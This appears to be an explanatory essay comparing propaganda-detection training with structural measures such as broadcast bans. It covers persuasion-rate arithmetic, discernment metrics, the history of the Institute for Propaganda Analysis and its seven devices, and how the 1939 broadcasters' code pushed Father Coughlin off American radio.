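# Teaching citizens to detect propaganda compared with structural measures against it: the record since the 1930s

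## Two ways of limiting propaganda and how to compare them

Propaganda is organised communication meant to move the opinions or actions of many people towards an end set in advance. Examples include wartime leaflets, party broadcasts and networks of fake social media accounts. The content need not be false, since a campaign can pick true facts and repeat them until listeners hear little else. Scholars disagree about how much harm persuaders do when they have a stake in the outcome. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a survey of the field evidence, contrasts writers such as Walter Lippmann, who thought the powerful could easily manipulate citizens, with others such as the publicist Edward Bernays, who held that even a self-interested message carries useful information.

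Since the 1930s democracies have tried to limit propaganda in two ways. The first is detection training, which is any teaching meant to help people recognise and resist manipulative or false messages. Much of it is taught as media literacy, the ability to find, analyse and judge media messages. Some of it uses inoculation, a method modelled on vaccination that exposes people to a weakened form of a persuasive attack, with a refutation, so that they resist the full attack later. Prebunking warns people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it.

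A structural measure changes who can reach an audience, what it costs them, what rules they must follow or what competition they face. It does not depend on each listener being alert to propaganda. Examples include a ban on a foreign television channel, a licence rule that obliges a radio station to carry opposing views, and public money for a rival broadcaster.

People trained to detect propaganda can use that training on any channel, but it helps only if they apply it when they encounter propaganda. A ban protects untrained people too, but only on the channel it covers.

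Some measures mix the two approaches. A social media company that prompts every user to think about accuracy before sharing a post changes the system for everyone at once, without giving lessons, but the prompt limits propaganda only if users pause and judge well. *Countering Misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Culloty and Suiter, 2023) classes such prompts as nudges, which work by changing the setting in which people choose. Whether a measure counts as a nudge also depends on whose choice is being considered. *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) gives the example of a ban on cigarette displays in shops, which is a nudge for smokers, who can still buy cigarettes, but a legal order for shopkeepers. A law requiring platforms to show accuracy prompts would likewise be a nudge for users and a legal order for the platforms.

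### Counting the persuaded

To compare a course with a ban, one needs a common unit. Economists often use the persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message, and not already in agreement, who change their view or behaviour because of it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as:

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

T is the treatment group, which the message targets, and C is the control group. The terms yT and yC are the shares of each group who take the action being studied, such as voting for a party, while eT and eC are the shares who actually receive the message. The share who would have acted with no message at all is y0. Researchers can seldom observe y0, so they usually use yC instead. Multiplying by 100 turns the result into a percentage.

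A 1998 get-out-the-vote experiment in New Haven shows how a persuasion rate is calculated. Turnout was 47.2% in the group that canvassers tried to visit and 44.8% in the control group, a gap of 2.4 points. But the canvassers spoke to only 27.9% of their targets, so the effect per person reached was about 8.6 points. Since 44.8% would have voted anyway, dividing 8.6 by the remaining 55.2 gives a persuasion rate of 15.6%. The rate for postcards in the same experiment was about 1%.

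In the survey, the spread of Fox News on American cable between 1996 and 2000 had a persuasion rate of 11.6%. The rate was 7.7% for NTV, an independent Russian channel that opposed Vladimir Putin's side in the 1999 election. The same measure can also be applied to older radio broadcasts, such as Father Coughlin's sermons of the 1930s.

These rates don't transfer neatly from one case to another because, as DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn, each is an average that varies with the quality of the message and the audience's prior beliefs. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula also often overstates the true causal rate. A high rate can also go with very few converts. In a population where 80% already vote, a mailer that reaches one person in ten and raises turnout by one percentage point has a persuasion rate of 50%.

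### Better judgement or general distrust

Trials of detection training usually show people headlines and ask how much they believe each one. They rarely measure how people vote. The obvious score is belief in the false headlines, but it can mislead badly because someone who has learned to distrust everything will do well on it.

In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) instead recommend measuring discernment, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. The invented figures below use a belief scale from 0 to 100.

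| | True items | False items | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Course A | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Course B | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Course C | 75 | 45 | 30 |

Courses A and B both cut belief in false items by ten points, so a trial that used only false headlines would rate them equally. But course B's pupils are no better than before at telling true from false. They have become more suspicious of everything, and because most news people see is true, their added suspicion falls mostly on true news. Course C would look like a failure in a trial that used only false headlines, although its pupils tell true from false as well as course A's do.

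Subtracting average belief in false items from average belief in true ones counts a point of belief in a true item the same as a point of disbelief in a false one. Guay and colleagues want researchers to state that value judgement in advance or choose other weights, and also to report the two averages separately. The measure can also miss the effects of propaganda, because a campaign built from selected true facts may change a listener's vote without reducing their discernment.

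### A worked comparison

In an imaginary country of 1,000,000 people, a propaganda campaign reaches 300,000. None of them agreed with its message beforehand, and it persuades 10% of them, or 30,000 people.

Suppose a training programme reaches a fifth of that audience, 60,000 people, and cuts their susceptibility by a quarter, from 10% to 7.5%. The campaign then persuades 4,500 of the trained and 24,000 of the untrained, or 28,500 in all. Suppose instead that the government blocks the main channel and halves the reach, but 40% of the 150,000 people who lose access find the material elsewhere. This movement of audiences or propagandists to another channel is called substitution. The campaign then reaches 210,000 people and persuades 21,000.

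So the block prevents 9,000 conversions and the training 1,500. Training prevents a share of conversions equal to its coverage times its effect, here 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. For the block, the share is the proportion of the audience it cuts off times the proportion of those people who stay away, here 0.50 × 0.60, or 30%. With other inputs, training would prevent more conversions than the block only if its product were larger.

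Training could also become the better option if people found other routes to the propaganda, but more than 90% of the blocked audience would have to do so. Wider coverage is not enough by itself, because training the whole audience still leaves 22,500 people persuaded, more than blocking does. With full coverage, though, training wins if it cuts susceptibility by more than 30%, or if more than half of the blocked audience finds another route.

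A less obvious assumption is that everyone is equally persuadable. The 60,000 who go looking for blocked material may be the ones most open to it. If the message would persuade 25% of them and none of the 90,000 who drift away, the average across all 150,000 is still 10%, but the block doesn't prevent anyone from being persuaded.

The comparison also depends on how long each measure lasts. If the block covers one campaign while the training stays fully effective through seven campaigns of the same size, the training prevents 10,500 conversions and the block 9,000. If the lessons fade within weeks, training loses this advantage. A government can also do both, which in this example leaves 19,950 people persuaded, provided the share of trained people in the remaining audience is the same as before the block. These figures exclude the legitimate programmes that a block takes off the air and the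 true reports that a clumsy course teaches people to doubt.

### What kinds of evidence can settle it

Real cases seldom supply all of those inputs, and the evidence for them varies in strength. Randomised trials are the best guide to cause and effect, because chance decides who gets the training and the groups should otherwise be alike. But most trials in this field take place in the unrealistic setting of a survey or laboratory, and published results may overstate the effect of training. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) cites an analysis of 126 trials run by two American government "nudge units", covering 23 million people. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals, and selective publication explained about 70% of the difference. Those trials tested many kinds of nudge, so the figures don't apply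 directly to courses on propaganda, but selective publication is a reason for caution about the published results of those courses too.

In a natural experiment, an accident of geography or business determines who is exposed to a message, as when some cable systems carried Fox News and others did not. These studies measure real behaviour on a large scale, but they assume that the accident was unrelated to the audience's politics.

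Before-and-after audience data can show that viewing fell when a ban began. But they can't easily separate the ban's effect from that of a war or an election in the same month, and they measure reach rather than belief. Country rankings are even weaker evidence, because a nation that scores well for resilience may have good media lessons but may also have trusted institutions, a strong press and a language that few foreign propagandists speak. Testimony from teachers, officials and pupils is the weakest evidence of effect, though for some older programmes it's the main record of what happened in the classroom.

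This order favours training because researchers can assign pupils to a course at random but can hardly assign half a country to a different broadcasting law. Chater and Loewenstein argue that treating trials as the gold standard therefore pushes policy towards remedies aimed at individuals. *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects* (2024) notes that relatively few studies examine society-level interventions. A structural measure may lack a trial only because nobody could randomise it.

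### The displacement argument

Chater and Loewenstein, behavioural scientists who spent years designing remedies for individuals, go further and now think that this work helped to hold back reform. They call a focus on personal choices the "i-frame" and a focus on rules and institutions the "s-frame". In their account, companies that profit from the existing rules promote the i-frame in public and lobby over the rules in private. Researchers then supply individual remedies, which disappoint, while pressure for regulation weakens. Their best-known case is the oil company BP, which popularised the personal carbon footprint with an online calculator. They restated the argument for general readers in *It's on You* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2026).

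Some of the support for displacement comes from general psychology, such as the tendency to hold one framing of a problem at a time and to overrate personal causes. These tendencies make displacement plausible but don't establish it. The main evidence comes from experiments. In one, mentioning a scheme to enrol households in green electricity by default reduced support for a carbon tax, but the effect disappeared once people learned how little the scheme would achieve. In Japan, households that had to list their own energy-saving actions became less favourable to such a tax. *Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 1,800 participants on climate, retirement saving and public health. People who read about individual remedies were more likely to hold individuals responsible, and to give money to a group that educates individuals rather than one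 that seeks systemic reform.

Chater and Loewenstein consider the results of inoculation and similar training against misinformation small and hard to scale. They worry that the promise of such training will make tighter regulation of social media seem less necessary, but they do not test whether it does.

The nearest evidence from this field concerns the researchers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, collaboration or employment. Such ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and sparse in work on platform dynamics. Displacement would produce this pattern, but so would companies backing scholars who already studied users.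 Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot definitively show that industry money redirects attention.

Chater and Loewenstein report several objections from defenders of individual remedies. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, says that in his time in government he never saw individual remedies crowd out structural ones, and he dismisses the survey evidence as unreliable. Richard Thaler, his co-author, points out that researchers can test only what officials permit, so a record of modest trials is weak evidence of what bolder ones might do. Other critics argue that small average effects can hide large ones in the right setting, or that the line between individual and system is too blurred to support the argument. The most common reply is that the two approaches are complements. Chater and Loewenstein accept this in principle, but they worry that politicians will adopt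 the cheap remedy to avoid the difficult one, and that individual remedies will take up researchers' limited time and funding.

*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) later provided evidence against them. Participants in Iran and Australia saw different mixtures of individual and systemic climate policies. In the second experiment, with about 625 Australians, some saw only individual measures, which should have made displacement most likely. Their support for systemic policies did not fall, and they still placed more responsibility on government. The finding on responsibility directly contradicts the result of Hagmann and colleagues. At most, displacement seems to occur under some conditions, and nobody in this exchange has measured it for propaganda. The competition for research time is easier to believe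 because it requires no psychological mechanism.

### The Carnegie review

*Countering Disinformation Effectively* (Bateman and Jackson, 2024), a guide for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compared ten policies by how much researchers knew about them, how well they seemed to work and how easily they would scale. No policy did well on all three counts. Media literacy teaching helped people identify false stories, but reaching large numbers was expensive and took years. Bans on foreign state media reduced access but also prompted retaliation against democratic media. Bateman and Jackson advise governments to use a mix of measures, adjust it as evidence arrives, and give more attention to long-term structural reform. They use "structural" for slow, costly investments in general, so they count media literacy as structural, along with support for local newspapers, even though it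 works through each citizen's judgement.

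## The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, 1937–1942

From 1937 until early 1942, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, a non-profit organisation in New York, taught Americans to recognise propaganda. It published a monthly bulletin, books and classroom guides, and schools still teach its list of seven propaganda devices.

The Institute's founder, Clyde Miller, believed that propaganda had once fooled him. In June 1918, as a reporter for the *Cleveland Plain Dealer*, he heard the socialist leader Eugene Debs speak against the First World War. He told the district attorney that Debs had broken the Espionage Act and later testified for the prosecution, and Debs received a ten-year sentence. *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* (Schiffrin, 2022) retells the story from Miller's own account, in which he learned how propaganda worked during six months in France and became convinced that Debs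 had been right. Miller went into publicity and then joined Teachers College at Columbia University, where he taught courses on public opinion. When the Institute opened, *Time* magazine called him "one of the most skillful propagandists of his time".

Edward Filene, a Boston department-store owner and liberal philanthropist, funded the institute. At a meeting in March 1937 he asked how Americans could become less susceptible to propaganda, and Miller then drafted a proposal. Later that year Filene offered Miller $10,000 and agreed to fund the work for three years. He died a month before the first bulletin came out in October.

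Hobbs and McGee write in *Teaching about Propaganda* that Filene spent more than $1 million on the Institute. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $10,000 grant, or with Miller's complaint in early 1938 that he was short of funds.

### Why Miller chose analysis

In its first bound volume, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) listed three ways to deal with propaganda: suppress it, answer it with counter-propaganda, or analyse it to see how much truth it contains. Miller objected to suppression on constitutional grounds. He argued that free speech includes the freedom to propagandise, and that an unpopular opinion may turn out to be a good one. He considered counter-propaganda legitimate but thought it "often intensifies cleavages". He also argued that attacking dangerous speakers directly flatters them with attention and so adds to their influence.

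He thought analysis avoided these drawbacks because people would still support a good cause after examining it. That assumption became harder to defend as the country prepared for war and critics complained that analysis was weakening a cause they considered good.

The Institute knew that part of the problem lay with the people who controlled the press, radio and film, and it promised regular appraisals of them and their interests. Its bulletins on newspapers described how a small-town editor who cannot afford to lose advertisers gradually softens the paper's line. But the remedies it offered were for readers to be more critical and journalists more professional. Its charter barred it from trying to influence legislation, so it could not have campaigned for a law on newspaper ownership or radio time.

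### The seven devices

*Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) traces the list to Miller's lectures at Teachers College. An early version had only six devices and used "flag waving" for what became "transfer". In the autumn of 1937 Miller urgently needed material for the new bulletin, so he adapted what he had. The result, *How to Detect Propaganda*, appeared in November without his name.

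*The Fine Art of Propaganda* (Lee and Lee, 1939) was the best-known application of the devices. It used them to analyze the radio speeches of Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Detroit whose antisemitic broadcasts had an estimated 30 million listeners. Lee and Lee defined each device and gave some questions that a listener should ask.

| Device | What the propagandist does | What the listener should ask |
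|---|---|---|
| Name calling | Gives an idea a bad label, such as "Red" or "Fascist" | What are the merits of the idea without the label? |
| Glittering generality | Attaches an idea to a "virtue word", such as "freedom" | What does the word mean here, and does the idea fit it? |
| Transfer | Borrows the authority of something revered, such as a flag or a cross | Is there a legitimate link between the symbol and the proposal? |
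| Testimonial | Has an admired or hated person speak for or against the idea | Why should anyone trust this person on this subject? |
| Plain folks | Presents the speaker as an ordinary person | What are the ideas worth apart from the speaker's manner? |
| Card stacking | Selects facts, falsehoods and distractions to make the best or worst case | What are the alternatives, and what is the evidence for each? |
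| Band wagon | Tells members of a group that the rest have already joined | Does the programme serve the group or harm it? |

With each device, the listener spots it, sets it aside, and judges the rest of the message on the evidence. The Lees accepted that honest speakers use these devices too. A doctor's testimonial may add emphasis to sound advice, so finding a device is a reason to check a claim, not proof that it's false. They also gave each device a symbol, which *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis* (Lee and Lee, 1995) reproduces. Name calling has a thumb turned down, plain folks an old shoe, and card stacking an ace of spades. The Institute printed such symbols after phrases in political speeches so that readers could see the devices accumulate line by line.

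The book's short passage on the word "democracy" illustrates the method. The Lees imagine a speaker who tells an audience what "the United States must do to preserve democracy" and then promotes a "Corporate State". They call this one of Coughlin's tricks. In a corporate state, a system associated with Mussolini's Italy, state-supervised bodies of employers and workers take over much of the role of elected representatives.

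"Democracy" is a glittering generality here. Listeners take the word to mean what they learned about democracy at home, at school or in church, assume the speaker means the same thing, and become less critical. To counter this, they should ask what the speaker means by democracy, whether a corporate state has any real connection with it, and whether they would want a corporate state if nobody had mentioned democracy.

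The same test applies to the Lees, who call the corporate state an "anti-democratic notion" and Coughlin's argument a trick without giving evidence for either label in the passage. By their own definition this is name calling, although both labels may be accurate. Readers can use the devices to recognize a form of argument, but they need to know something about corporate states to judge whether one is undemocratic.

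### The ABCs and the classroom

In December 1937 the Institute published a second list, which asked more of its readers. The "ABCs of propaganda analysis" told them to:

- ascertain the conflict behind a piece of propaganda;
- behold their own reaction to it;
- concern themselves with the propaganda of today;
- doubt that their opinions were really their own;
- evaluate the beliefs they had inherited;
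- find the facts before reaching a conclusion; and
- guard against "omnibus words", whose meaning changes from one listener to the next.

Much of this is about the reader rather than the propagandist. The Institute suggested that members of a study group write an "intellectual autobiography" explaining what they believed, who they had learned it from and why they still believed it. A group leader might also stop a heated argument and ask everyone to examine the attitudes it revealed.

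Hobbs and McGee regard the ABCs as a forerunner of modern media literacy teaching and wonder why the devices outlived them. They suggest that the ABCs may have upset local religious and political leaders by asking pupils to treat their own families as a source of propaganda. Edgar Dale, a media educator on the Institute's board, attributed the devices' popularity to their being "seven neat, easily understood principles". There were also seven ABCs, so the number can't be the whole explanation. The devices were also quicker to use, because labelling a slogan takes much less time than examining one's upbringing.

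At De Witt Clinton High School in New York, the English teacher Helen Davis gave her class a student's letter from *Scholastic* magazine titled "In Defense of Hitler". Her pupils checked it for factual errors and prejudice, wrote replies, and sent the ones they voted best to the magazine. Its editors then published their own analysis and drew up a policy on fascism. Pupils at Evander Childs High School, also in New York, wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". Hobbs and McGee suspect that some other classes just memorised the seven devices for a test.

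### How many people it reached

Several of the figures for the Institute's reach come from the Institute itself or from people who worked for it.

| Measure | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers to the bulletin by 1938 | 4,000 | Later account by Alfred and Elizabeth Lee |
| Schools, colleges and universities in a trial study programme | More than 400 | The Institute, 1938 |
| Teachers in correspondence with it | About 2,500 | Sproule's history of the Institute |
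| Sales of *The Fine Art of Propaganda* | About 30,000 | Sproule's history of the Institute |
| Copies of the bulletin sold | More than 18,000 | The Institute, 1942 |
| Pupils using its methods by the late 1930s | One million | The Institute |

The circulation figure of 18,000 must leave out most of the copies sent to subscribers, because 4,000 subscribers to a monthly would receive 48,000 copies in a single year. At $2 a year, those subscriptions would have brought in at most $8,000 annually, which helps explain why the Institute always depended on donors.

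The figure of one million pupils is harder to check. If the 2,500 teachers had taught all of them, each would have taught 400, which is possible over a few years. Other teachers used reprints, and Sproule found many reprint requests in the Institute's files. But a pupil counted as "using its methods" might have spent a whole term on propaganda or only one afternoon.

Even if the figure of a million pupils is accurate, it is modest beside the Institute's own target. According to its first bulletin, about sixteen million young people would reach voting age over the next seven years, and a million pupils would be about 6% of them. If the lessons had cut each pupil's susceptibility by a quarter, as in the previous section's example, they would have prevented less than 2% of the conversions in that generation. *The Fine Art of Propaganda* sold well for a book of its kind, but that was roughly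 one copy for every thousand of Coughlin's estimated listeners.

The Institute also made public demand for its work look stronger than it was. In its first bulletin, it claimed that most Americans believed students should analyse propaganda, and cited a Gallup poll. In that poll, 62% of voters had said that schools should teach the facts about all forms of government, including communism and fascism, but the question did not mention propaganda. The Institute's survey of teachers was more relevant, since 98% of 500 teachers favoured critical study of propaganda in schools, though professors at Teachers College and New York University had run the survey.

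### Recognising propaganda and resisting it

A pupil who has learned to recognise a band wagon appeal may still be persuaded by it. To find out whether the training helps pupils resist propaganda, researchers have to show the same persuasive message to trained and untrained pupils and compare how far their opinions move.

Experiments at the time had encouraging results for students' skills. Edward Glaser, who had helped prepare the Institute's opinion tests, reported in 1941 that practice in analysing propaganda improved students' critical thinking. Later reviewers counted a 1939 Iowa experiment as a similar success.

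Osborn himself drew a gloomier conclusion. His doctoral study at the State University of Iowa, *An experiment in teaching resistance to propaganda* (1939), set out to measure resistance. He wrote that critical thinking may well require knowledge and intelligence, but that his results strongly suggested a person could have plenty of both "and yet be highly susceptible to propaganda influences" (quoted in *The NEA's de-emphasis of propaganda in its promotion of critical thinking*, an online history, 2016). The two verdicts on his work are compatible, because pupils can get better at reasoning exercises without becoming harder to persuade.

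Sproule reads the experiments in the same way. He writes that researchers quickly found the seven devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing attitudes. In defence of the devices, he adds that Miller had designed them as a framework for criticism. Yet Miller promised more, writing that the Institute's full programme "does immunize students" against propaganda that incites racial and religious hatred. Psychologists later based experiments on this comparison with vaccination.

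Recognizing propaganda might not protect people from it. A voter may see through a candidate's plain-folks act and still like the candidate. Naming a device doesn't supply facts to rebut the claim, and someone who is angry or frightened may not stop to look for devices. Miller partly conceded the point in 1941, when he wrote that "merely to detect propaganda and go no further may be worse than useless". His answer was to have pupils examine their own biases as well.

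By then the teachers' organisations that had promoted the method were losing faith in it. The National Council for the Social Studies, a branch of the National Education Association, had devoted its 1937 yearbook, *Education Against Propaganda*, to teaching the techniques. Its 1942 yearbook judged that approach too narrow and complained that it had not made students any less susceptible. Howard Anderson, who wrote the introduction, and the education scholar Hilda Taba both cited Osborn. Taba also objected to the aim itself. She argued that resisting propaganda was purely negative, because it taught students to fend off other people's harmful ideas and did little to help them reason constructively about their own.

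One doctoral experiment is weak evidence for a general verdict, and the change may have had other causes. According to Sproule, many teachers sought a replacement because critics said the devices bred indiscriminate scepticism. Most chose methods that avoided society's leading persuaders. By 1942, pupils typically practised relating premises to conclusions in hypothetical or non-political cases. This was closer to the general reasoning Taba wanted and much less likely to make a newspaper owner complain to the school board.

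### The critics and the Institute's answers

Teachers who used the material complained most often that it made pupils cynical. Hobbs and McGee quote a 1939 report that students tended to become "cynical and 'smarty'", and another educator asked in 1941 whether the lessons simply taught students not to trust any newspaper, commentator or politician. Miller replied with an estimate that perhaps two students in fifty became temporarily cynical or defeatist, while the work strengthened the vast majority's belief in democracy. If he was right, and a million pupils really took part, about 40,000 became cynical or defeatist for a while. To settle the argument, someone would have had to test pupils' belief in true reports as well as false ones.

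The columnist Max Lerner turned the teachers' worry into a political charge. He said that the Institute was creating a "nation of amateur detectives" who looked for hidden propaganda in every attempt to warn them about the Nazis, and that the resulting indecision helped Hitler. The Institute analysed British as well as German propaganda. Its usual reply was that detection was only the first step, and that citizens then had to judge whether the propaganda served a socially useful end. This answers Lerner's objection in principle, but only detection caught on.

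In the autumn of 1937, Bernays criticized the Institute's method on different grounds, calling it "superficial and unscientific" and mocking the idea that one could sieve out the propaganda and be left with nuggets of truth. He made his living from persuasion, so he had reason to dislike a campaign against it, but he also suggested that the Institute put its effort into empirical research on public opinion. Miller agreed that nobody knows what absolute truth is, but defended the Institute's scientific standing by naming the distinguished scholars on its board. Bauer (2024), in *Glittering Generalities*, points out that this reply is itself an example of transfer.

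Some of those scholars had their own doubts. The sociologist Robert Lynd passed on an undergraduate's remark that the devices article read like a high-school freshman's summary of an academic book. In February 1938 the Institute's president, the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril, forwarded a subscriber's complaint about "worthless stuff" and admitted it was true enough to hurt. Weeks later he wrote that "we are wearing the seven propaganda devices to a frazzle" and feared the bulletin would become a thin sheet for elementary schools.

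Miller accepted much of this, and from May 1938 the bulletin ran case studies of particular campaigns, with more about who was behind them and what they wanted. By early 1939 the bulletin had mostly stopped using the labels, though the Institute still taught them in schools.

That change partly answers the sociologist William Garber, who wrote in 1942 that breaking a statement into parts does not necessarily lead to understanding it. He said that anyone who concentrates on verbal tricks forgets the social conditions that let fascist methods succeed. His criticism fits the seven devices well, but the later bulletins less so. The 1938 issue on German fascism still used the devices but also discussed high unemployment, the neglected middle class and the industrialist Fritz Thyssen's funding of the Nazi party.

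### Partisanship, money and the end of the Institute

Historians disagree about whether the Institute was flawed from the start or a good idea that others destroyed. Sproule, its main historian, attributes the decline of the devices chiefly to politics. Liberals who had worried about agitators at home became concerned with rallying the country against Hitler, and a general suspicion of persuaders no longer served that aim. Social scientists were also turning to experiments and statistics, for which the devices were of little use because their categories overlapped. Schiffrin accepts most of this account and adds two other causes, attacks by the anti-communist press and the hostility of Miller's dean at Teachers College. She still thinks the Institute is worth remembering, both as an early case for media literacy and for its limits in a polarised country.

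Bauer judged the Institute more harshly after going through its papers. In June 1937 Filene had written to Miller that his contributions would probably be limited if the project became largely a "scientific" movement instead of real "propaganda" against pressure groups. He chiefly meant the business interests fighting Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The Institute then defined good propaganda as whatever conformed to democratic principles, and its list of these included the freedom to organise for better working conditions and freedom from theories of racial superiority. Americans were still fighting over both in 1937. Federal law had protected collective bargaining for only two years, and much of the country kept black citizens from voting. Bauer argues that the Institute treated political disagreement with its own side as a failure to think clearly.

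The letters also show how much the board worried about appearances. The historian Charles Beard compared one draft to a Communist party tract and told Miller that reports should be "as colorless as a telephone book". Miller hoped that a run of dry early issues would make conservative readers more willing to accept later ones that might upset them. Cantril warned in 1939 that people such as the pollster George Gallup were accusing the Institute of analysing only reactionary propaganda. Miller usually replied that at least 90% of propaganda was reactionary. A month after Cantril's letter, the bulletin ran a long study of communist propaganda despite objections from Leonard Doob, a Yale psychologist on the board who feared that it would help the anti-communists in Congress.

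Bauer's evidence about Filene's motives is strong, but Filene died before the first bulletin appeared. The evidence about the others is more mixed. They argued for months about how to sound impartial, but they may also have been trying to be impartial. Partisan founders can still produce a usable tool, and Bauer himself applies the Institute's categories of name calling, transfer and glittering generalities to criticise its own prose, where they work well. The partisanship more likely limited the Institute's audience, since conservatives who saw its course as New Deal propaganda were unlikely to learn from it.

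The Institute had also become politically vulnerable. In May 1939 Miller offered material on American fascist groups to Martin Dies, who chaired the House committee on un-American activities. In January 1940 the Institute's bulletin criticised the committee's methods, and by February 1941 the committee was investigating the Institute. That month *Common Sense*, a left-wing anti-communist magazine, accused the Institute's new editorial director of following the Communist party line in an earlier job. Miller had asked the magazine's editor for evidence, but the editor printed the accusation instead.

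The last bulletin came out on 9 January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor. It said that in wartime readers might misunderstand dispassionate analysis and opponents of the government might misuse it. Miller disagreed because he thought a country at war needed propaganda analysis more than ever. In a letter about the draft, he gave another explanation: "The simple fact is that the Institute does not have the money". Subscribers were not renewing.

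The timing supports him, since the draft seems to have followed a contentious board meeting in late October 1941, more than a month before the United States entered the war. The board was also split, and its former president, E. C. Lindeman, had resigned that year because he agreed completely with Roosevelt's interventionist policy and felt he had become a partisan. The dean's hostility matters less to the closure than to Miller's later treatment by Teachers College, which put him on leave in 1943 and dismissed him in 1948.

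Readers whose subscriptions had not run out received the magazine *Common Sense* for the remaining months. A year earlier, *Common Sense* had called the Institute "a subtle propaganda agency".

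## Access to American radio, from Father Coughlin to the end of the Fairness Doctrine

While the Institute for Propaganda Analysis taught readers to analyse Father Coughlin's speeches, the radio industry was arguing over whether to keep selling him airtime. CBS, a national network, had picked up his programme in 1930 and dropped it a year later because he would not tone down his attacks on the financial elite. Coughlin then bought time from individual stations and built his own network, which had 33 stations by 1936 (Wang, 2020, *Technology, Media, and Political Change*), so CBS's refusal made little difference to his access to radio.

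### How Coughlin lost his stations

On 20 November 1938 Coughlin spoke about Kristallnacht, the Nazi attack on Germany's synagogues and Jewish businesses earlier that month. He blamed Jews for their own persecution and said the Nazis had been lenient. WMCA, the New York station that carried him, had received the script three days earlier. According to Time, the station's staff found factual errors, told him where to find documents that disproved his statements, and got an assurance that he would correct the errors. He did not, and after the speech a WMCA announcer told listeners that Coughlin had "uttered certain mistakes of fact".

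The following Sunday WMCA cancelled the programme because Coughlin had not submitted his script in advance. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, reported the decision in *YMCA Bars Coughlin Broadcasts; Condemns Inciting Speech*, misprinting the station's name in the headline. That day, 48 other stations broadcast a recording of the disputed speech. Stations in Chicago and Philadelphia also dropped him, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Radio Stations Stopped a Public Figure From Spreading Dangerous Lies*, but most of his network kept him.

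The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the stations' trade body, went further in July 1939, when its convention voted six to one to adopt a code that barred member stations from selling time for the discussion of controversial issues. Candidates for office and either side of a ballot question could still buy time. Anyone else could discuss a controversy only if a station gave them the time free, and stations were supposed to let listeners hear both sides.

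The NAB insisted that the code was about a principle, not Coughlin himself. Many people thought otherwise, and his was the first case on the code committee's list. He was a large buyer of airtime. *Ban on Coughlin Under Code Indicated*, a report in the trade magazine *Broadcasting* on 1 October 1939, the day the code took effect, put his spending on airtime and telephone lines at $6,600 a week.

The code worked slowly because it exempted existing contracts. Variety (1939) reported that most of Coughlin's contracts ran into 1940. Stations in Syracuse, Rochester, Worcester and Columbus appear to have dropped him within two weeks, but in Worcester a second station, WORC, took over the programme. John Shepard, who ran a New England network, planned to keep him until October 1940 and argued he had no choice, since most of the other stations were doing the same. Broadcasting (1939) still counted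 44 stations carrying him in mid-October. The committee had not decided how to punish a station that disobeyed, and earlier talk of expulsion from the NAB had faded.

The decisive change came when the contracts ran out. Coughlin went off the air in the spring of 1940 and planned to return in October. In July JTA's *Air Code Gives Coughlin Difficulty in Finding Outlets for Radio Talks* (1940) reported that no New York station would carry him and that his agent expected to sign only small, outlying ones. Coughlin then told his congregation that he would not resume. According to JTA's *Coughlin Reported Abandoning Fall Broadcasts*, he said only that the broadcasters' replies to his requests for time would make the reason clear. In a statement that JTA carried, the NAB called this "a real milestone in self regulation" and said its headquarters had not contacted any station about him, apart from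 one committee statement on his proposed political broadcasts. But the same committee had ruled on his programme a year earlier, so stations already knew its position.

Coughlin still had his weekly newspaper, *Social Justice*, which endorsed the Republican Wendell Willkie for president in 1940. In 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the federal government banned it from the mail as seditious under the Espionage Act. Coughlin's superiors in the Church ordered him to give up either politics or the priesthood, and he returned to his parish. Closing the channels he used had taken more than three years and action by the broadcasting industry, the federal government and the Church.

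### The other speakers the code kept off the air

Walton Cole, a Unitarian minister in Toledo, had been buying time on independent stations to answer Coughlin. WJR, the Detroit station where Coughlin's broadcasts originated, refused to carry Cole's recordings, and Cole complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations. The code then stopped Cole from buying time for replies on any NAB member station. Broadcasting's *First Code Act Brings NAB Discord* (1939) reports that Cole called the ruling "eminently fair", promised to stick to uncontroversial subjects, and said he had only ever wanted to answer Coughlin, not to silence him.

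The committee also applied the rule to J. F. Rutherford, the leader of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose broadcasts it would bar if they attacked any race or creed or disparaged another religion. It rejected paid programmes for the Townsend Plan, a popular scheme for old-age pensions, but both sides could still buy time in California, where voters were about to decide on a similar scheme called "$30 every Thursday". Supporters of a pension scheme could therefore buy time once it was on the ballot, but not while they were building the support to get it there.

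Enforcement was uneven. Elliott Roosevelt, the president's son, gave his opinions on American neutrality in a sponsored programme, and *Broadcasting* reported that he was ignoring the code.

John Patt, a vice-president of WJR, called the rule "the first shackle on freedom of speech on the radio". He warned that popular commentators with sponsors would have to stop giving opinions or move to hours when few people listened, and said stations could instead offer opponents equal time on the same terms. The American Civil Liberties Union objected to hearing this from a company whose Detroit station had just refused to let Cole reply. It supported the code, even though the code applied to its own broadcasts, because free time gave people without money the same access to radio as people with it.

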